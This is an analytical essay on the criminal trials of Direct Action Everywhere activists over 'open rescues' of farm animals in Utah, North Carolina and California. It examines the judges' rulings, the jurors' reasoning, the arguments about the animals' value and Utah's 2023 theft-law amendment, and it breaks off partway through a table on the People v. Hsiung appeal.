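Prosecutors originally brought four felony counts, which could have meant decades in prison. By the trial, they had reduced these to two counts of burglary, one for each building they said the activists had entered, and one count of theft. Each burglary count was a third-degree felony carrying up to five years, and the theft was a misdemeanor carrying up to six months. The defense suspected that prosecutors had narrowed the case to keep out evidence about conditions on the farm. During the trial, the judge dismissed one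 burglary count for lack of evidence, which reduced the maximum sentence from ten and a half years to five and a half.

Three of the five people charged took plea deals, which according to The New Republic barred them from publicly disparaging Smithfield. An activist who accepts that condition gives up most of the reason for the rescue. Hsiung and Picklesimer turned down offers that involved no jail time. Marceau and colleagues, including Hsiung, write that going to trial was the plan from the start.

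Judge Jeffrey Wilcox moved the trial from Beaver County to St. George, in Washington County. Beaver County had a small jury pool, and Smithfield was a major employer there. In June 2022 the company had announced cuts that threatened the jobs of a quarter of the county's workforce, and the defense feared that residents would blame the activists. Jury selection began in St. George on October 3.

### What the judge kept from the jury

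Hsiung and Picklesimer had planned to rely mainly on a necessity defense. They hoped to show that nobody enforced cruelty law against the farm, so taking the piglets was the only way to help them. Utah's animal cruelty statute exempts livestock when their treatment follows accepted or customary farming practice, and prosecutors rarely charge farms in any case.

Wilcox barred the necessity defense before trial. *Establishing (Non)Human Significance* tentatively says he did so because the defense was not available in Utah at all. If so, he did not need to decide whether the piglets were in imminent danger, whether the activists had a lawful alternative, or whether the defense can apply to protecting a pig.

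The judge also excluded the virtual-reality video and any evidence about the activists' motives, saying the case was about burglary, not animal rights. Janise Macanas, an assistant attorney general, had argued that the footage would "cause an improper and emotional reaction within the jury." This is a reasonable legal argument, since judges may exclude even relevant evidence if it is likely to make jurors decide on feeling. But the prosecution then repeatedly cited the video, which jurors could not watch, as proof of what the defendants had done.

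Some of the smaller rulings seem harder to defend. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Animal rights activists found not guilty on all charges* reports that Wilcox had the defense crop out half of a photograph of one piglet to remove the mother's bloody teat. He stopped Picklesimer's lawyer, Mary Corporon, from calling the farm "industrial." He also blocked most of Hsiung's questions about whether Smithfield's public image explained the prosecution, although FBI notes of an interview with a Smithfield executive recorded concern about the company's reputation.

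The judge did allow evidence about the health of Lily and Lizzie, because prosecutors had to prove that the animals had value and their health affected that value. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, considers this the key ruling in the case. It let the defense show dozens of photographs and videos of the piglets, call experts on their condition, and argue that taking them was a rescue, even though Utah law has no exception for rescues.

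The jury therefore heard part of what a necessity defense would have contained, but as evidence of the piglets' price. When Macanas suggested that rescue was only another word for taking, Hsiung said no and compared the piglets to a dog in a hot car. Jurors could consider that comparison, but the judge had not instructed them that it could justify what he did.

The acquittal was therefore not a ruling on necessity. Wilcox made the only ruling on necessity, and it went against the defendants. A jury verdict also comes without reasons and binds no other court, so the acquittal established no legal right, although Common Dreams (2022) called it "a landmark decision establishing the legal 'right to rescue.'"

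### Whether they went in to steal

Hsiung, a lawyer who represented himself, told the jury that he had removed the two piglets. He said in his opening statement that he was doing this against the advice of almost every attorney he had consulted. Because he admitted taking the piglets, the defense had to contest other elements of the crimes.

For burglary, the state had to prove that the activists intended to commit a crime in the building, in this case theft. The defense argued that they went in to film gestation crates and decided to take the piglets only after seeing how sick the animals were. The best evidence for this was a remark Hsiung made on camera before the entry, which Faunalytics' *Jurors' Reflections On The Smithfield Piglet Rescue Trial* quotes as "if there's something we'll take it." The jury gave weight to the word "if," which it took to mean that the activists did not know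 when they entered that they would have a chance to take anything.

This is a rather weak legal argument. A man who breaks into a house meaning to take jewelry if there is any surely intends to steal when he enters. Hsiung's condition was also easy to meet, because state veterinarian Dean Taylor testified that about 15 percent of piglets die before weaning, and a complex of that size always has sick ones. Utah's burglary statute further weakens the argument because it also covers people who form the intent to steal while unlawfully remaining in the building.

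The defense fought hard to show jurors the whole video, but the excluded footage would probably have hurt its case. According to Faunalytics, that footage included the line "we always rescue at least one animal." Hsiung and Picklesimer had also taken part in other open rescues around the same time, including removals of hens in California and turkeys in Utah. One juror later said that a pattern of such removals might have made the jury more likely to convict.

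Faunalytics advises investigators to record their intentions before they go in, and to say that they will rescue injured or dying animals if they happen to find any. But a statement made on a lawyer's advice is weaker evidence of what the activists intended. Each open rescue also adds to the public record, so the argument gets weaker the more often the same people use it.

Corporon made a separate, simpler argument for Picklesimer, saying that her client was there to operate an "enormous" camera and could hardly have carried a squirming pig at the same time. The lead prosecutor, Beaver County Attorney Von Christiansen, answered that everyone in the group had a job and that Picklesimer's was vital, because the video had helped bring in $50,000 in donations to DxE in 2017. This is a fair point about joint responsibility, although the prosecution had kept the video from the jury.

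The defense's argument about the defendants' intent when they entered could defeat only the burglary charge, because someone who enters a building without planning to steal can still commit theft once inside. To win on the theft count as well, the defense needed the jury to doubt that the piglets were worth anything.

### What a dying piglet is worth

According to St. George News (2023), the jury instructions said jurors could not convict if the animals had no value. The prosecution valued each piglet at $42.20, or $84.40 in all. Taylor took the figure from a US Department of Agriculture chart of pig prices by type and season.

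In reply, the defense called Sherstin Rosenberg, a veterinarian at an animal sanctuary. She testified that the price chart did not apply because it covers weaned pigs of 10 to 12 pounds, while Lily and Lizzie were much smaller and still dependent on their mothers. She also said that both had almost no chance of surviving at Smithfield, and that keeping either alive would have cost hundreds of dollars in veterinary care. Both had diarrhea, almost certainly from an infection that could spread to other pigs. The defense argued from this evidence that the piglets were a liability to their owner and that the activists had taken nothing of value.

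Taylor returned to the stand and said that Rosenberg had exaggerated the piglets' condition and that Smithfield could have treated them for a fraction of her estimate. Hsiung then asked about staffing. The complex had one or two veterinarians, each of whom would have had to see some 1,600 pigs a day, so it seemed unlikely that anyone would have seen these two piglets. Taylor's testimony suggests that the state disputed how sick the piglets were, although Marceau and colleagues write that "no one disputes" that they would have died without the activists.

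The argument has a gap, because an owner does not have to pay for a vet. If a sick piglet has a 5 percent chance of growing into one worth $42.20, it is worth about $2.11 on average, before the cost of feed and labor. A vet's bill of several hundred dollars doesn't reduce that value to zero, since the farm can decline to treat the piglet, and the defense itself said that Smithfield routinely threw sick animals away.

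If the same piglet also has a 5 percent chance of infecting and killing one healthy littermate worth $42.20, the expected loss cancels the expected gain, and any spending on feed makes the piglet worth less than zero. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that Rosenberg's evidence about diarrhea was more important than her evidence about the cost of treatment. The defense needed only a reasonable doubt about whether the piglet's value was above zero.

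Hsiung asked a Smithfield manager, Richard Topham, whether piglets had value to the company when it threw them into dumpsters. Wilcox told him not to mention that again. It was probably the most relevant question anyone asked about value, because how a company treats its sick piglets is better evidence of their value to it than a national price chart.

In his closing argument, Christiansen compared the rescue to a shopper deciding to save a dented can from a grocery store. The comparison is legally sound, because a dented can still belongs to the store, but it seems to have been a mistake, since one juror later called it "ludicrous."

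The defense's argument was also awkward for the activists. They believe that a pig's life matters regardless of its market price, and Picklesimer called Lily and Lizzie "priceless" outside the courthouse. Corporon had told the jury that sick piglets "plainly and simply, have no value." The two claims are consistent, because one is about moral worth and the other about money, but an acquittal on this ground still treats the animals as property, as the prosecution did. It also protects only rescuers who take the sickest animals, and not someone who takes a healthy but suffering sow out of a crate.

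### What five jurors said

The jury deliberated for several hours and returned its verdict on Saturday, October 8. It had eight members, the usual number for a Utah felony case without a possible death sentence, and Hsiung gives the same number in *What I Learned from the Smithfield Jury*. In *Bill would undermine Utah's jury system*, R. Lynn Carlson (2023) remembers serving "along with eight of my peers," which would make nine and probably includes an alternate. A Faunalytics summary of a law review article mistakenly refers to twelve jurors. A language model drafted that summary, and staff then edited it.

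Justin Marceau, a law professor at the University of Denver, designed and conducted formal interviews with the five jurors who volunteered within two months of the trial. The University of Denver's *Smithfield Trial Juror Interviews* contains the lightly edited transcripts, without names. The jurors discussed the piglets' value, the defendants' intent, the missing video, the lawyers' behavior and whether the trial had changed how they thought of animals. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, then analyzed the transcripts to find which arguments had persuaded the jurors.

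One of the main reasons for the verdict was that the jurors found the piglets had no monetary value. They were at first reluctant to say the piglets had no worth, because they saw them as living beings with a worth of their own. They eventually decided that the theft charge concerned only money, and that caring for the piglets would have cost Smithfield more than the animals could bring in. The jurors also believed that the two men had not intended to steal.

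The "right to rescue" mattered much less than the headlines suggested. Only two of the five jurors interviewed mentioned the idea, and none described it as critical. Faunalytics still thinks lawyers should consider using it, because some of the jurors' remarks about moral value and dogs in hot cars suggest they might be sympathetic. That is possible, but the jurors were never asked to apply the argument, so their sympathy is weak evidence that it would win.

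Much of what the jurors said was about the prosecution. All five were troubled that they could not see the video, and they felt that somebody was hiding something from them. Picklesimer had guessed this, telling The Intercept that suppressing the video made jurors feel "like they are being treated like babies." Some found the prosecutors condescending, and they said people in rural Utah already have to overcome a stereotype. According to the Faunalytics summary of the law review article, jurors also found it sinister that the government had used FBI agents in armored vehicles to hunt for two piglets.

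All five said the trial had made them more receptive to animal welfare. One gave up ham, another took up activism, and a third still thought pigs are here for people to eat but now wanted farms to treat them better.

These interviews are much better than guesswork, but they have limits. Three of the eight jurors did not take part, and because the verdict had to be unanimous, any one of them could have had a different reason that mattered just as much. Jurors who volunteer to talk to an animal law professor are probably friendlier to the defendants than those who don't. Marceau had led a successful court challenge to Utah's ag-gag law, and he later wrote with Hsiung and represented him on appeal. Jurors may well have known what kind of answer he would welcome, though this doesn't mean that he distorted what they said, and the university published the transcripts for others to check.

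The jurors' memories may also be unreliable, because by the time of the interviews the verdict had been national news and some jurors had read about the case and themselves online. Faunalytics worked only from the interviews and did not compare them with the testimony or exhibits. No interview can show what the same eight people would have done if they had been given a necessity instruction or shown the full video, including its line about always rescuing at least one animal.

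### Conscience or reasonable doubt

The verdict can be read as jury nullification, an acquittal by jurors who thought the defendants were guilty under the law. Hsiung had admitted taking the animals, and in his closing he asked the jury to "make a decision of conscience." He said their verdict could make companies more compassionate and the world kinder, even for a baby pig on a factory farm. He came close to asking for nullification without using the word. Marceau and colleagues describe the jury as partly motivated by the failure to enforce cruelty laws against the farm, which was not a legal reason to acquit.

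The interviews better fit the other explanation, that the jurors had a reasonable doubt about an element of the crime. Jurors who had decided to ignore the law would not have needed to struggle over whether "value" meant money or inherent worth, or to study the word "if" in one of Hsiung's sentences. Their moral feelings about value favored conviction, because they did not want to call the piglets worthless. Jurors told St. George News that they acquitted mainly because of the legal instruction on value.

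There is reason to be cautious about this, because a juror who nullified might not want to admit it to a law professor, or to herself, and "the state didn't prove value" is a respectable thing to say afterward. The Faunalytics summary of the law review article suggests a middle position, that the question of value gave jurors "a legal way to vote their conscience." This seems the most likely account. An unsympathetic jury would probably have noticed the gap in the value argument, which is that a sick piglet might still be worth a dollar or two. These jurors disliked how the state had treated them and the defendants, so they had little reason to look for ways to save its case. But they still wanted a legal ground for acquitting, and the question of value gave them one.

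The choice of charges helped the defendants. Corporon pointed out in her closing that prosecutors could have charged Picklesimer with another offense, such as trespassing, but chose burglary and theft. In New York, Durand's jury accepted that the hens had no value and still convicted him of trespass. The Utah jury had no trespass count to consider. The value of the pigs would have been irrelevant to a trespass charge, so an acquittal on that charge would have been much stronger evidence of nullification.

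### Utah rewrites its theft law

Carl Albrecht, who represents Beaver County in the Utah House, introduced a bill within months of the verdict. He said farmers needed protection from activists who declare themselves inspectors and raise money from the publicity. Christiansen, who had just lost the case, spoke for the bill at its committee hearing. Committee member Casey Snyder asked whether neglecting his Mustang hatchback would entitle a stranger to put tires on it and drive it away. The committee approved the bill 11–0, and the House passed it 65–4.

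The first version of the bill also covered domestic animals. Opponents objected that it would make someone who broke a car window to save a dog a felon, and the sponsors removed domestic animals from the bill. The legislature chose to protect both pig farmers and people who rescue dogs from hot cars, which is fairly good evidence that it would have rejected Hsiung's comparison between rescuing a dog from a car and taking piglets from a farm.

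Carlson called the bill a "knee-jerk reaction" that undermined the jury's work. Picklesimer (2023) made a similar complaint in *Utah undermined the jury system to shield Big Ag from scrutiny*, after Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill that March. This objection seems overstated. The law is not retroactive, so the verdict stands, and deciding what counts as theft is a legislature's job. If the jury acquitted because of an instruction about value, lawmakers who disliked the result were right to look at the instruction.

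It is less clear how much the law changed. The Utah Legislature's *Theft Defense Amendments* (2023) provides that taking livestock because it was "sick, injured, or a liability to the owner" is not a defense to theft. But Hsiung and Picklesimer had argued that the prosecution failed to prove value, an element of the crime, which is not a defense in the strict sense. The amendment doesn't declare that all livestock has value or change the definition of theft. If value is still an element, the prosecution must still prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, and a defendant can still argue that it has not.

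Albrecht more or less conceded this, saying that lawyers could still make the argument but that it would no longer be a legal defense the prosecution had to rebut (Beal-Cvetko, 2023, *Bills addressing piglet theft, funding for rural mental health advance*). In practice, a judge who knows why the bill exists will probably refuse the instruction the 2022 jury found decisive, and may also exclude much of the veterinary evidence. A defendant convicted after such rulings would have a reasonable appeal.

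The amendment does not affect the argument that the activists formed no intent to steal until they were inside, and it keeps Utah's existing defense for a person who honestly believed that she had a right to take the property in the way she did. Kenneth LeVasseur tried a similar defense in Hawaii and failed. A Utah rescuer who sincerely believes in a right to rescue might also try it, although that belief is harder to hold honestly now that the legislature has addressed the subject, especially for a lawyer.

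The amendment probably weakens the necessity defense, because courts tend to reject that defense where lawmakers have already made the choice at issue. Before 2023, a Utah rescuer could argue that the legislature had never considered dying piglets, but it has now considered them and sided with the owner.

Prosecutors elsewhere can avoid this problem without a new statute by not charging theft. Kristen Stilt, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that prosecutors in the California cases she was discussing were "notably not charging the defendants with theft," and she traced this to the Utah dispute over what a dying piglet is worth. If the charge is trespass, the state does not have to establish the animal's value, and the defense loses its easiest way to tell the jury how sick the animal was.

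## Other jury trials in North Carolina and California

Faunalytics found that the Utah jurors acquitted partly because they thought the piglets were worth nothing to Smithfield. A prosecutor might therefore expect to do better if the animal were healthy or the charge were not theft. Three other DxE trials offer a partial test of this. All four defendants admitted taking the animals, and video of what they did was online within hours.

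| | Wayne Hsiung | Alicia Santurio and Alexandra Paul | Zoe Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and verdict date | Transylvania County, North Carolina, December 2021 | Merced County, California, March 2023 | Sonoma County, California, October 2025 |
| Animals | One goat, six days old | Two chickens | Four chickens |
| Charges | Felony larceny; felony breaking and entering | Misdemeanor theft | Felony conspiracy; two misdemeanor trespass counts; misdemeanor vehicle tampering |
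| Longest possible sentence | About seven years | Six months | Four and a half years |
| Value of the animals | $250 | $16.32 | About $24 |
| Verdict | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty on all counts |

### The goat in North Carolina

One night in February 2018, Hsiung and three other activists entered a barn at Sospiro Ranch, a small goat farm owned by Curtis and Susan Burnside, and left with a newborn goat. They streamed it live on Facebook. Berkeleyside (2021) reports that Hsiung had broken into the same farm once before to take a goat. He conceded in the video that the ranch was not a factory farm. The pen was dry, with fresh hay on the floor and enough room for him to crouch inside.

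The two sides disagree about whether the goat was sick. DxE said a vet had found pneumonia. Curtis Burnside wrote that the goat was healthy until Hsiung carried him out into the rain and later fed him incorrectly, which made him inhale his milk. In the video, the goat looks alert and jumps around in the front seat of the getaway car. If Burnside is right, the rescue caused the illness that was supposed to justify it. He also wrote that the mother goat cried for days.

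The jury heard very little of this dispute. Judge Peter Knight excluded a vet's testimony about the goat's condition and rejected a motion based on the claim that a sentient animal cannot be property under the larceny statute. Hsiung, who represented himself, tried to explain his reasons in his opening statement, but Knight sustained so many objections that Hsiung could not finish it.

The argument that the animal was worthless would have been hard to make here anyway. The Burnsides sell goats for breeding and land management, and some for meat, and Pork Business' *Animal Activist Wayne Hsiung Found Guilty of Felony Charges* gives the animal's value as $250. A low value would not have reduced the charge either. In *State v. Hagler* (1966), the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that larceny following a felonious break-in is a felony whatever the stolen goods are worth.

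Hsiung testified that he went to the farm with the "intent to save a life." This testimony was sympathetic but legally risky, because felony breaking and entering depends on what a person intends to do once inside. Ten months later in Utah, he denied having had any such plan when he went in, and the change may well have helped him.

Knight gave Hsiung a suspended sentence of six to 17 months with two years of supervised probation, and ordered him to pay the $250. Hsiung told Democracy Now! (2021) that the prosecutor hugged him at the end of the trial. He called the conviction a victory, saying that people sympathize with activists who accept punishment. He also said he would appeal, but the state's appeals courts do not appear to have published a ruling.

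Burnside wrote that Hsiung took the goat partly to raise money for DxE. Berkeleyside found that DxE spent $17,935 on animal care in 2019, about 2.5 percent of the $726,692 it raised. Hsiung answered that most rescue groups pay only for immediate veterinary bills. The figure is fair evidence that DxE is mainly a campaigning organization, which DxE has never hidden, but it doesn't show what anyone believed about this goat.

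### The chickens on the Foster Farms truck

On September 28, 2021, Santurio and Paul, an actress best known for *Baywatch*, ran up to a truck that had stopped outside a Foster Farms slaughterhouse in Livingston, California. They opened a cage, took two chickens and ran back to their car. DxE published a video of this within an hour and named both women. The company valued the birds, which the activists named Ethan and Jax, at $8.16 each.

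Paul said that she and Santurio turned down five plea deals (Vellucci, *Judge Axes ‘Necessity Defense’ in Chicken Rescue Case*, 2023). One would have involved no jail time and eventually cleared the charge from their records (Vox, *The fight against factory farming is winning criminal trials*, 2023).

Their lawyers asked Judge Paul Lo to allow a necessity defense. They said Santurio had seen Ethan collapsed with his legs splayed and, having cared for similar birds, recognized the signs of acute pain. They compared Ethan to a dog in a hot car and pointed out that California law already lets people trespass to give an animal necessary food and water. To show that the women had no lawful alternative, they cited a complaint about Foster Farms that another group, Mercy for Animals, had made to the Federal Trade Commission without result. This was rather weak evidence, because the complaint concerned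 misleading labels and the commission does not handle animal rescues. Santurio's own complaints were more relevant. She said she had contacted animal control, the sheriff, the district attorney and the state attorney general, and none had replied.

Lo did not reach these questions. He agreed with the prosecution that necessity protects only people, and refused the defense.

His other rulings mostly favored the defendants. He let them present evidence about the birds' value and ordered Foster Farms to hand over the flock's health records. He excluded a company vice president who would have testified about the birds' value, because the prosecution had named him only two days before trial. He also allowed two defenses based on what the women believed: mistake of law, and advice of counsel, which covers people who reasonably relied on their lawyer. Jurors could not see the hidden-camera footage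 from the slaughterhouse or read the legal opinions on open rescue. But the women could describe their conversations with lawyers and say they thought they had a right to take the birds, according to Turlock Journal's *Foster Farms chicken rescuers found not guilty*.

This gave the jury at least two ways to acquit. The defense argued that the birds were too sick to enter the food supply and therefore worthless to Foster Farms. Ethan died four days after the rescue, and a necropsy report from the University of California, Davis, found a contagious coronavirus and two kinds of bacteria. Sherstin Rosenberg, the veterinarian who had testified in Utah, told the jury that the virus can kill up to 60 percent of infected birds and that the bacteria were a risk to public health. The truck's driver said that birds died on his truck every day.

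In Plant Based News' *Why I Risked A Jail Sentence*, Santurio recalls that the trial revealed Foster Farms allows diseased birds to be processed for pet food. She presents this as a scandal, but it also suggests that a sick bird had some commercial use, which leaves a gap in the argument.

The other argument for acquittal was good faith, since a person who honestly believes she is entitled to take something does not intend to steal it. Publishing one's name within the hour is decent evidence of such a belief. Santurio, a defendant, writes that three of the twelve jurors said afterward that they based their decision on the defendants' openness. This secondhand account of three jurors cannot show which argument persuaded the jury.

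The prosecutor, Travis Colby, treated the case as a simple theft, although he conceded in closing that "the chicken business may not be a pleasant business." Before the trial, Foster Farms had called the allegations of inhumane treatment "without merit." The jury deliberated for nearly six hours and acquitted both women. Santurio remembers the defense team putting the odds of acquittal at 20 percent at best, and one lawyer puts them at 10 percent in Simple Heart's *How We Won the Foster Farms Trial (Podcast)*.

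The district attorney in Merced maintained after the verdict that open rescue was illegal, and DxE replied that it would continue.

### The chickens at Petaluma Poultry

On June 13, 2023, Zoe Rosenberg, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, took four chickens from the grounds of Petaluma Poultry, a working slaughterhouse. It belongs to Perdue Farms, one of the largest poultry companies in the United States. Rosenberg went in dressed as an employee, with a fake badge and an earpiece, and carried the birds out in a red bucket while about 50 activists rallied outside.

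Prosecutors dropped the theft charge before trial. UnchainedTV's *Why Opening Statements in Zoe Rosenberg’s Chicken Rescue Trial Will Go Down*, from an outlet sympathetic to Rosenberg, suggests that they had learned from Merced. Her lawyer, Chris Carraway, said the birds were worth less than $25, and Davis Vanguard's *Animal Rescuer Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days for Saving Chickens* (2025) puts the figure at $24, but price no longer mattered to the verdict. The Independent's *Jury reaches verdict in trial of activist who took chickens* (2025) lists the charges that remained:

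- conspiracy, the only felony
- trespassing to interfere with a business
- trespassing on land where someone is holding an animal for human consumption
- tampering with a vehicle

The trial lasted about seven weeks, from September 15 to October 29, 2025. Pretrial motions and jury selection took up the first three.

The Sonoma County District Attorney's Office's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025) gives the prosecution's account of the planning. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg's associates repeatedly entered the closed plant at night through a cut fence. They planted hidden cameras and photographed and took internal business records. The group also put tracking devices on all twelve of the company's transport trailers. On June 13, while Rosenberg was removing the chickens, a second team set off the alarms and opened the front gate so that a larger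 group could rush in. A third team stopped a company truck in another county and took more birds.

DxE's own daily notes on the trial confirm much of this. Zirbel (2025), in *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch*, summarizes the testimony of Michael Bailey, who runs cybersecurity at Perdue. Bailey found that someone had used three office computers and sent files to an outside email address. The intruders had probably read the login from a sticky note beside the machine. Perdue shut down its computers for a day to check for viruses, and Bailey found none.

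The defense tried to separate Rosenberg from the break-ins. Her original co-defendant, Raven Deerbrook, had pleaded no contest to two misdemeanors. KQED's *Berkeley Animal Rights Activist Found Guilty in Sonoma Chicken Theft Case* (2025) reports Deerbrook's testimony that she had begun investigating the plant before Rosenberg was involved, and had cut the fence and placed the trackers herself. A sheriff's deputy also said he could not connect Rosenberg directly to the trackers. This testimony helped Rosenberg less than it might have, because a conspirator need not carry out every part of the plan herself.

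Rosenberg described the chickens as covered in feces, bruises and wounds. The district attorney's office says the defense produced only two photographs, which showed two of the four birds and none of those conditions. It also says jurors saw no medical records and heard no expert veterinary testimony. Tanner (2025) reports in *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch* that Carla Cabral, a trained veterinary technician, testified as an expert in animal caretaking. Cabral had looked after the birds for a month and described diarrhea, wounds, trouble walking and, in one bird, trouble breathing.

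The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since a technician is not a vet, but the evidence was clearly weaker than in Merced. On cross-examination, Cabral said that none of the birds had a fever. Deputy District Attorney Matthew Hobson suggested that the diarrhea might have come from the stress of traveling in a bucket. Petaluma Poultry denied mistreating the animals. All four chickens survived, so the defense had no necropsy results.

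The parties also disagreed about why some carcasses were bright red. Rosenberg took the color as evidence that workers were boiling birds alive, because a chicken that misses the blade can enter the scalding tank conscious. The company said the red was a dye that federal rules require on meat unfit for people to eat. Carraway replied that dye would have colored the feathers and feet too, but only the skin was red in the activists' photographs.

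**What the jury heard about motive.** Poultry Producer's *California Activist on Trial for Alleged Poultry Farm Trespass and Theft* reports that a judge had refused the necessity defense earlier in 2025 on the grounds that the conduct was deliberate. At trial, Judge Kenneth Gnoss barred witnesses from discussing investigations before 2023 or at other sites. DxE complains that jurors therefore never learned what county animal services had found at another Petaluma Poultry facility. The group, quoted in Local News Matters (2025), says officials there saw emaciated birds with wounds that exposed bone.

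Rosenberg could still talk, within limits, about how earlier investigations had shaped her beliefs. She could mention a hen named Rose, whom local law enforcement had let activists take from a Petaluma Poultry farm. Gnoss also told the jury to acquit her of conspiracy and of trespass with intent to interfere with a business if she had made a good-faith mistake about the law. The judge in Hsiung's 2023 trial in the same county had refused that instruction.

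Carraway built his closing argument on it. King (2025) reports in *Perdue Rescue Trial Court Watch* that he told jurors that Rosenberg had relied on a legal opinion from a former federal prosecutor, that she had reported cruelty at the plant without result, and that police had stood by or even helped at some of her earlier rescues. He said she did not have to be right about any of it, because "It's what Zoe believed."

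Hobson answered that the lawyer who wrote the opinion shared Rosenberg's views on animals. He also asked the jurors whether, if they thought someone was boiling dogs alive in a building, they would go in the next day or wait for weeks. The rescue coincided with DxE's annual conference and with Rosenberg's twenty-first birthday, and Hobson said she wanted publicity. He asked why anyone was filming when they could have carried more buckets.

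The question about dogs is a strong argument that there was no emergency, but a weaker one against good faith. A person can plan something for weeks while honestly believing it is lawful, and getting a legal opinion takes time. She can also hold that belief and want publicity. The fake badge seems more damaging. Rosenberg could say she needed it to get past people who disagreed with her about the law, but jurors might reasonably wonder why someone with a right to enter would pretend to be an employee.

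Even a jury that believed Rosenberg completely would have had trouble acquitting her on every count. The mistake-of-law instruction did not cover the other trespass charge or the vehicle charge, and Hobson pointed out that she had admitted the conduct behind both.

The jury took three and a half hours to convict her on all counts. On December 3, Gnoss sentenced her to two years of probation and 90 days in jail, 60 of which she could serve through alternatives such as home confinement. The district attorney had asked for six months in jail with no alternatives.

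Gnoss also ordered Rosenberg to pay Petaluma Poultry $102,548.09, a figure that Newser's *Chicken-Stealing Activist Gets 90 Days* (2025) takes from the San Francisco Chronicle. The amount could still change, because Rosenberg planned to contest it at a later hearing. It is more than 4,000 times the value of the chickens because it reflects the disruption to the slaughterhouse, where production stalled on June 13 and employees had to work an extra Saturday. Much of that cost may have come from the larger crowd's intrusion, and quietly removing four birds would probably have avoided it.

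In *Sonoma County Verdict and Sentencing in the Trial of Direct Action Everywhere* (2025), Perdue Farms promises to donate any restitution to local food banks. The company's lawyer, Herb Frerichs, accused DxE of training and paying staff to carry out dangerous intrusions. The district attorney's office said that Rosenberg's allegations had led people to repeatedly show up at employees' homes, and that courts had issued two restraining orders. Rosenberg refused to apologize for getting sick animals medical care. DxE said that on appeal she would seek permission to argue necessity and present more evidence of cruelty.

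### Why two juries acquitted and two convicted

With Utah included, these trials produced two acquittals and two convictions. The charges seem to be the best explanation for the different verdicts. In both acquittals, the defense could argue that the animals were worthless. In the North Carolina conviction, the goat was worth $250 and the vet could not testify. The Sonoma County conviction involved no theft charge.

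A New York jury acquitted Adam Durand of the theft-related charges but convicted him of trespass, which supports this explanation. The same jurors decided all the charges after hearing the same evidence, so neither locality nor planning can explain the different verdicts. This is one case, but it is a cleaner comparison than any between different trials.

The verdicts in the four trials don't track how much jurors heard about motive, although activists often blame convictions on judges who exclude it. The Merced jury heard a lot about the defendants' beliefs and acquitted, while Rosenberg's jury heard a fair amount and convicted. Jurors in Utah and North Carolina heard little about motive and reached opposite verdicts. Evidence about the animals' health fits the results better, since it was strong in the two acquittals, thin in Rosenberg's case and absent in Hsiung's. But its effect is hard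 to separate from that of the charge, because judges admit veterinary evidence more readily when the state has to prove that an animal had value.

Juries acquitted activists in Merced County and southwestern Utah, which both have large livestock industries, so hostility in farm country doesn't fully explain why verdicts differ by place. Juries in Sonoma County, on the edge of the San Francisco Bay Area, have convicted DxE activists twice. The county had also had years of conflict with the group, including mass actions at two farms and a failed 2024 ballot measure to ban factory farms. Jurors there may have been tired of DxE, though nobody seems to have published juror interviews that would test this.

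Planning probably hurt Rosenberg. Disguises, trackers and copied files made the operation easy to describe as a conspiracy and harder to see as a sincere rescue. Santurio and Paul took their birds from a public road in a few moments. Yet Hsiung's group in Utah also went into buildings at night with a plan and special cameras, and that jury acquitted. The scale of the operation may matter more than whether it was planned, or the documents that Rosenberg's colleagues took along with the animals may have been decisive.

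Four trials are too few to show which of these explanations is right. There are six ways to choose two trials out of four, so an irrelevant feature present in two of them has a one-in-six chance of matching the two acquittals exactly. Anyone who checks six such features should expect about one to match by luck. The trials also weren't independent, because Hsiung was a defendant in two of them and represented Paul in a third, and both sides changed their approach as they learned from earlier results.

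Many cases never reach a jury. In Iowa, prosecutors dropped charges against the DxE activist Matt Johnson shortly before his trial over a piglet rescue and an undercover investigation. In September 2026, the judge in the Vera Goat Dairy case granted diversion over the prosecution's objection. Diversion suspends a prosecution, and the court dismisses the charges if the defendant meets certain conditions. This is an excellent result for most defendants, but it is less useful to activists who want a "right to rescue," because it produces neither a verdict to publicize nor a conviction to appeal.

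## The Sonoma County appeal, People v. Hsiung

Diversion leaves an activist with no conviction to appeal, but in November 2023 a Sonoma County jury convicted Wayne Hsiung of conspiracy and two forms of trespass over mass actions at two poultry farms. On April 30, 2026, three appeals court judges unanimously held that the trial judge was right to refuse him the necessity defense. They still overturned two of the three convictions, because the jury should have heard that he sincerely believed the defense applied. The Animal Legal & Historical Center (2026) has published the full opinion, People v. Hsiung, 120 Cal. App. 5th 319.

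### Two farms and two legal opinions

In July 2016, DxE began investigating Sunrise Farms, which kept about 800,000 hens. Hsiung went in several times through unlocked doors and filmed birds that appeared sick, injured or unable to move. He showed the footage to Sherstin Rosenberg, the veterinarian who later testified in Utah and Merced. She saw severe overcrowding and sick or injured hens that had trouble reaching food and water. The activists complained to state and local agencies, including the district attorney and the sheriff, but none of them acted.

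Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor in San Francisco, also watched the footage. On May 17, 2018, she gave Hsiung a written opinion on each element of necessity, including the emergency. She concluded that a person who removed sick animals from the farm "should be able to successfully argue for a necessity defense."

Twelve days later, on the last day of that year's Animal Liberation Conference, Hsiung brought the opinion and several hundred activists to Sunrise. Michael Weber, one of the owners, told them to leave. Hsiung referred him to Aviram's opinion and walked past him toward a barn, where employees struggled with activists over the door. Activists got into a second barn and removed several chickens. Others locked people to farm machinery or held a candlelight vigil just outside the property. DxE livestreamed the whole event, and police arrested Hsiung and many others.

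Hsiung played a smaller part at Reichardt Duck Farm. Other DxE activists had been gathering evidence about the farm since about 2014, from public records and by entering it. Hsiung showed their footage to Rosenberg and to Bonnie Klapper, a former federal prosecutor. Klapper advised that the activists could legally enter to rescue the ducks or give them food and water.

On June 3, 2019, activists took several ducks from Reichardt to a vet. Some used bicycle locks to attach themselves by the neck to the farm's processing line. The line unexpectedly started moving. Workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt, but the incident damaged it. Hsiung disapproved of lockdowns and did not join in, but he had given the activists legal advice while they planned. Later that day he led a vigil outside the farm and offered food and water to everyone there, including the police, who arrested him again.

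### The trial and the jury's questions

Hsiung represented himself at the trial, which began on September 8, 2023. None of the four final charges was theft, so he could not win by showing that the birds were worthless.

| Count | Charge | Jury, 2023 | Appeals court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to refuse to leave private property (felony) | Guilty | Reversed |
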